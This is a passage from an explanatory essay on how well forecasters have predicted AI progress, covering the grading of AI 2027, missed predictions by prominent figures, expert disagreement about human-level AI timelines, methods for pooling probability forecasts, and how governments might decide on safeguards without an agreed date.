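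In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. The ranking is Todd's own judgement of forecasts he chose himself, and it isn't based on a common score. It agrees with the tournament on one point, that superforecasters were further off than experts about AI.

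### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes more checkable numerical predictions than most scenarios. Its lead author and a co-author graded the predictions for 2025 themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They converted each result into a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July 2026 with more data. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes a little over 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes 16 months.

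AI improved at fixing software much more slowly than predicted. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. For September 2026, the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

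These percentages can depend heavily on the baseline used. Progress on task length was at 104% of the pace the authors' model implied, but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which they had drawn incorrectly.

A score of 65% or 75% would be poor for a central forecast, but *AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. Events moved more slowly than in the scenario but faster than most other people had forecast, so Todd counts it among the more accurate predictions. By METR's more recent estimate, from November, events are ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research.

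### Predictions that came too soon

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

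The headcount shows that Hinton gave bad career advice. It is weaker evidence against his technical forecast, because a hospital may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads some scans better than they do. Radiologists also do more than read scans, but Hinton drew a conclusion about the whole occupation from a claim about that one task.

In late 2024, Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That did not happen. AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Amodei has also said that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", so that forecast runs until the end of 2027.

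Only one of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026 came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet Paul Christiano that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and a Google DeepMind system did so with 35 points out of 42.

Todd's view of company leaders is kinder. He thinks anyone who had taken their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The two assessments are compatible, because a site that marks predictions only as hits or misses treats one that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. The site also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

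None of the four missed predictions came with a probability. If we treat all five settled predictions as 100% certain, their average Brier score is 0.8, close to the superforecasters' 0.82 on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters erred in the opposite direction. Neither set is a fair sample, but together they show that confident doubt about AI can score as badly as confident optimism.

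Rodney Brooks gave Ford the year 2200 for human-level AI. Since 2018 he has also published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, which he grades himself every January.

### From one year to twenty

Nobody has yet shown that people who forecast the next year well also forecast the next twenty well. If that were shown, we could find the best short-range forecasters and trust their dates for human-level AI.

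The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Listening only to the most accurate participants would therefore hardly change the group's long-range forecasts. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, because nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right.

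AI Digest's survey gave a similar result for timelines. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, an economist of AI who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mostly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, which another year of benchmark results won't settle.

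There is also reason to expect forecasters to be less skilled at predicting more distant events. Armstrong and Sotala note in their review of research on expertise that experts become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores every year gets that feedback, but someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2045 will wait nearly twenty years for a single result.

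A small error in the expected rate of progress also becomes a large error in the date when the event is far off. If AI advances at 75% of the pace a forecaster expects, an event forecast for one year from now arrives four months late. With the same mistake, an event forecast for twenty years from now arrives almost seven years late. Forecasters in early 2025 who didn't know whether the recent speed-up would last therefore faced modest uncertainty about 2026 but far more about 2040.

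AI seems harder to forecast than many other subjects even over short periods. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Forecasters did better than a simple formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Their advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions, though those questions may just have been harder.

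The next good test comes in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions will close. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, their squared errors will be 0.83 and 0.98 respectively. If he hasn't, the errors will be 0.008 and 0.0001, and the superforecasters will have scored better by too little to mean much.

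### From benchmarks to jobs

Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were mostly right about its economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds that they were right. AI spread through the workplace a little faster than they expected. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%.

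Epoch AI cites Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines expect. Revenue is an exception, because it has grown faster than either group forecast, and customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. But even $100 billion in annual revenue is small next to an American economy of around $30 trillion, so AI companies can grow very quickly for some time before the growth is noticeable in national figures.

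Correctly forecasting that AI would have no large effect on jobs so far doesn't show much skill. That forecast is close to the no-change formula that beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and it will be right every year until a large effect occurs. People with opposite views can also agree on it. Todd thought in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades to spread. Neither view implied mass unemployment by 2026, so we can't use its absence to judge which view is right about 2040.

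## What the spread of estimates implies

No forecaster has a good enough record yet to settle whose long-range dates to believe, so anyone planning for human-level AI has to decide what to make of the experts' wide disagreement. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, the middle half of experts gave between a 1% and a 60% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

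Some of this range comes from pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, which drew very different answers. But respondents also disagreed widely when answering the same question. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. On occupations, one large group of forecasts put the chance of full automation by 2100 near zero, and another put it near 100%.

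### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

A group's forecasts can be spread out because its members disagree or because each of them is unsure. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2030 and another's on 2050, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the forecasts are bell-shaped, each expert sees about a two-thirds chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years of their central date.

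Combining the two with equal weight gives a forecast centred on 2040. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their two centres, each of which is 10 years from 2040:

10² + 10² = 200, and √200 ≈ 14 years.

Half of the combined variance of 200 comes from the experts' own doubt and half from their disagreement. If both forecasts centred on 2040 but neither expert became any surer, the combined standard deviation would fall only from 14 years to 10, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

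*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports nearly the same split for LEAP's experts. Disagreement between them accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. These figures come from questions in the first three waves that let experts give a range, none of which was about the date of AGI. The balance varied by subject. Disagreement made up 59% of the variation for the share of new drug sales in 2030 that would come from drugs discovered with AI, but only 35% for the share of work hours that AI would assist in 2025.

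The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 results on AGI mostly show how uncertain individual experts are. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert's 25% and 75% dates are 2039 and 2065. That 26-year gap reflects a typical panelist's uncertainty, and the disagreement among panelists could be larger or smaller.

### Why experts disagree

Different definitions are the easiest cause to remove, because an organiser can give everyone the same one, but forecasters would probably still disagree widely. The job of a retail salesperson is easy to picture, yet when AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to be able to do it by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing.

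People also have different evidence. Staff at the leading AI companies see systems and internal records that outsiders don't. LEAP found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the AI industry, but this is a weak test of inside knowledge because only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading companies. The events of November 2026 are more informative. METR's report on Anthropic drew on internal data, and Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single reason they moved their dates. If more companies opened their records to outside evaluators, some of the disagreement would probably disappear.

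Some of the spread in estimates exists because people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* gives an example from METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete. If the length of those tasks keeps doubling every seven months, AI will handle month-long projects by the end of the decade, but if it doubles every four months, as it did in 2024 and 2025, AI will handle them in 2027. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, a disagreement that Lifland and colleagues said in August could lead to "vastly different predictions".

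The deepest disagreement is about whether automating AI research would soon lead to the automation of everything else. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that developers improve AI with data, computing power and better algorithms, and that automated researchers would directly contribute only the algorithms. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how far algorithms can improve while data and chips stay fixed. One study found that the biggest past advances in algorithms needed large increases in computing power to develop and test. If that is still true, a company with a million automated researchers could spend much of its time waiting for chips. But so many researchers might find ways to learn more from each experiment, a possibility nobody can test yet.

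Sceptics also doubt that intelligence is what limits discovery. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, which suggests that discoveries depend on the state of knowledge at the time as well as on brilliant people. This is a reason to doubt that a thousand times as much thinking would produce a thousand times as many discoveries, but a weaker reason to expect no speed-up at all, since someone still has to do the thinking once the necessary knowledge exists.

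Forecasters who agree on when AI will be able to do all AI research can still disagree widely about when it will be able to do all office work. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by 2030. One thinks that, if this happens, there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to do all other office work within five years, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. Ignoring other routes to that outcome, the first forecaster gives a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance that AI will be able to do all office work by 2035, and the second gives 5%. They could both read every METR report and still disagree this much. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree in roughly this way. METR (2025) ran its pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters partly to find where such disagreements were greatest.

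The rest of the spread is noise, because people misread questions, choose round numbers and give different answers to different wordings. LEAP's question about "rapid" progress, which titotal criticised, probably produced this kind of noise.

Better questions would reduce the spread that comes from definitions and noise. They could also show who disagrees about whether automated AI research leads to everything else, though they can't settle that disagreement. An organiser could ask for the date of automated AI research and then, separately, how long the remaining office work would take to automate after that. The two forecasters above would give the same answer to the first question and very different answers to the second.

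### "They disagree, so nobody knows anything"

If one expert gives a 1% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and another gives 60%, a reader who has heard only one of them has learned little about how likely it is. Whatever happens, at least a quarter of the experts will also score worse than someone who answered 50% without thinking, whose squared error would be 0.25. If full automation is feasible by then, the quarter who gave less than 1% will each have a squared error above 0.98. If it isn't, the quarter who gave more than 60% will each have an error above 0.36.

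Despite the spread, three quarters of the experts gave at least a 25% chance of full automation by 2103, so few think it is out of the question this century. They agree more about nearer events. In LEAP's first waves, even the lowest quarter of forecasts had AI assisting with up to 9% of American work hours in 2030, while the most recent estimate for late 2024 was about 4%. The experts disagreed about how fast AI use would grow, but hardly anyone seems to have expected it to stop growing.

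People who conclude that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive tend to apply that conclusion inconsistently. Someone who had no idea when it would arrive couldn't be confident that it won't arrive by 2035.

### "They disagree, so it is far off"

This doesn't follow, because disagreement spreads the forecast in both directions. Suppose the experts' combined forecast is bell-shaped and centres on 2050. With a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance of arrival by 2035 is about 7%. With a standard deviation of 20 years, it is about 23%. The centre hasn't moved, but the wider disagreement has more than tripled the chance of an early date. (It has also raised the chance of a very late one by the same amount.)

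A better version of the argument is that researchers who are close to a goal usually agree on how to reach it. Sarma and colleagues mention that AI may be in what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet share standards for what counts as evidence. In that case, the arguments about timing might continue until someone has a conceptual breakthrough. However, engineers could build human-level AI before those arguments are settled. They have improved AI enormously in the past decade without an agreed theory of why their methods work so well.

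Experts can disagree widely about something that is about to happen. In a 2025 LEAP survey, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The median estimate for 2030 was 20%. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026.

### "Take the average"

Different ways of averaging forecasts can give very different answers. The ordinary average of 1% and 60% is 30.5%. AI Impacts combines its respondents' curves this way, one year at a time.

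The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 1% is 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101 and 60% is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

√(0.0101 × 1.5) ≈ 0.123.

Converting back to a probability gives 0.123/1.123, or about 11%. The two methods differ even more when the sceptic is surer.

| Sceptic | Optimist | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
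|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 30% | 1.2% |

The ordinary average is the right method for someone who thinks one of the two experts has the right probability but can't tell which. The 1% and 60% figures then each have a 50% chance of being correct, which gives a combined probability of 30.5%. Its weakness is that it hardly responds to how sure the sceptic is. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the odds against the event would be about a hundred times higher, yet the average would fall by only half a percentage point.

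People who prefer the geometric mean of odds think that this confidence is informative. Their method also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. If some news doubles both experts' odds, the pooled odds also double, from 0.123 to 0.246. The ordinary average would rise from 30.5% to 38% if the experts updated before averaging, but to 47% if the update came afterwards.

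Adamczewski finds the geometric mean appealing in theory, but only if extreme forecasts should be taken literally. A single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, regardless of the others. He couldn't use the method on the unadjusted survey data because for nearly every year some of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. One solution is to limit extreme forecasts first, for example by treating every forecast below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. In the example, the geometric mean would then be 29%, almost the same as the ordinary average.

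Adamczewski found a similar match in the full survey data, where taking an ordinary average is roughly like disbelieving anyone who gives a probability below 10% or above 90%. He considers that extreme, since half of the respondents were asked to name the years for exactly those two probabilities.

Confident sceptics and confident optimists have both made poor forecasts about AI in the past, which is a good reason to distrust very confident forecasts of human-level AI. It is also a reason to combine forecasts using an ordinary average, or a geometric mean with the extreme answers made less extreme, rather than an unadjusted geometric mean, which a few answers of 0.01% can determine.

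Neither method is ideal even if every expert is well calibrated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that a simple average of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated. Suppose two experts start from even odds, see separate pieces of evidence, and each correctly conclude that an event is 80% likely. Both methods of pooling give 80%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. People who forecast AI mostly look at the same evidence, so it would be rash to make their average more extreme in this way, because that would count the same benchmark results many times.

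The median is a third way to pool the forecasts, and Adamczewski's median for 2048 across all the survey answers is 20%. Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should therefore name the method and give the range. This matters most when experts split into two camps, because an average of 50% may describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

### "Trust the best group"

We don't yet know which group of forecasters is most reliable. AI researchers have technical knowledge and superforecasters have forecasting skill, but Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each deserves when the question is AGI. Past accuracy doesn't settle it either, because nobody has shown that skill at forecasting AI one year ahead carries over to forecasting the next twenty years.

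Company leaders' incentives are a reason to discount their forecasts, but not to ignore them. The big technology companies planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025, but this spending may not be independent evidence that AGI is near, as some people take it to be. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most are often the ones making the boldest claims, so the claims and the spending may reinforce each other. A company may also invest heavily without believing that AGI is close, because it would lose too much if it were wrong and a rival built AGI first.

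Every group is also selected in some way, even when its organisers try hard to make it representative. In LEAP, 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. When the organisers gave these people less weight, the overall results hardly changed. Staff of the top 20 AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Few people outside those companies know whether the staff who didn't respond would have given earlier dates.

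The sensible approach is to give every serious group some weight, then check whether the decision depends on the exact weights. LEAP's median expert gives about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%). If a reader gives that forecast 90% of the weight and gives the other 10% to someone who thinks AGI by 2039 is 90% likely, the combined estimate is 27% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90%). So even a reader who strongly prefers LEAP's forecast should raise their estimate noticeably above it, unless they are sure that the people who expect AGI soon are wrong.

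### Deciding without an agreed date

Planners rarely need to know the median forecast year. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that takes eight years to build, such as a secure way to test and contain very capable AI systems. It is useful only if it is ready before human-level AI arrives. If work starts in January 2027, the safeguard will be ready in January 2035, and a five-year delay would push that to January 2040.

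Suppose a safeguard would be ready at the start of 2035 if work began now, or at the start of 2040 if work were delayed. Starting now would make a difference only if human-level AI arrived from 2035 to 2039, because the safeguard would be late either way before then and ready either way afterwards. If having it ready in time would prevent $100 billion of damage, and starting now costs $8 billion more than waiting, the expected benefit exceeds the extra cost only when the chance of arrival in those years is above 8%. Forecasts that differ on that chance can therefore lead to different decisions.

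| Median year | Chance of arrival before 2035 | Chance of arrival 2035–2039 | Expected gain from starting now | Worth $8 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 5% | 5% | $5 billion | No |
| 2050 | 15% | 20% | $20 billion | Yes |
| 2070 | 5% | 5% | $5 billion | No |
| 2032 | 55% | 5% | $5 billion | No |

The decision depends on how much probability a forecast assigns to the few years when an early start would help. The two forecasts with a median of 2050 lead to opposite decisions, while the forecasts in the first and third rows lead to the same decision even though their medians are 2050 and 2070.

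The forecast with a median of 2032 fits a view that Hastings-Woodhouse reports many people hold, that AGI will arrive either before 2030 or much later. They reason that AI companies can't keep increasing their spending at the current rate for much longer, since a $1 trillion computing cluster may be close to the most the American economy could support. If AGI doesn't arrive before spending levels off, its chance of arriving in any given year should fall. Someone with this view needs a safeguard that is ready in two or three years, even if it is cruder, because an eight-year project would probably either finish too late or start earlier than it needed to.

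A real government could also pay for only the first year of design work, which is usually cheap, and decide about the rest when it knows more. That option makes an early start attractive even to people who think early arrival is unlikely.

People who want governments to prepare for early arrival argue that its probability isn't small. Governments plan for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing that either is likely, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the main cost of preparing now would be paying for testing facilities and technical staff earlier than necessary.

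Lifland and colleagues go much further and want the whole industry to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI, with governments following through an international agreement. They want this because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and don't think companies are on track to make one that reliably does what people intend. The proposal fits their forecast, since a safeguard that takes eight years would be too late for AI expected next year, and slowing AI down gives every other safeguard more time. A two-year delay would let the safeguard in the example help even if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2033 or 2034.

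The objection is that preparing for early arrival has drawbacks. Badly designed rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, make it harder to release open models, and slow down defensive uses of AI. Sarma and colleagues add that these drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. And if a small chance of catastrophe were enough to justify any precaution, it would justify almost unlimited spending.

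People who consider the probabilities too unreliable to act on prefer measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives. For Sarma and colleagues, these include government expertise and testing, ways to track AI's progress, and forums for international coordination. A government can support all of these without deciding whether 1% or 60% is more accurate.

This is good advice, but governments still need to estimate how likely human-level AI is to arrive by a given date. A measure that would be useful whenever it arrives can still compete for money with hospitals and schools, so a government has to decide how much to spend on it and how quickly. Some of these measures also take years to set up, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest timelines. In 2024 wargames, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how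 much time they thought they had.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the measure being considered. Suppose a measure is useful only if full automation is feasible by 2048. If its benefit in that case would be 200 times its cost, it is worth adopting at any probability above 0.5%, so the expert who gives 1% and the expert who gives 60% should both support it. If the benefit would be five times the cost, the probability has to be above 20%, and the two experts will disagree. Basic testing of new AI systems may well be worth adopting even at a low probability. A long pause across the whole industry would cost far more if human-level AI turned out to be decades away, so people deciding on one will have to argue about the date.
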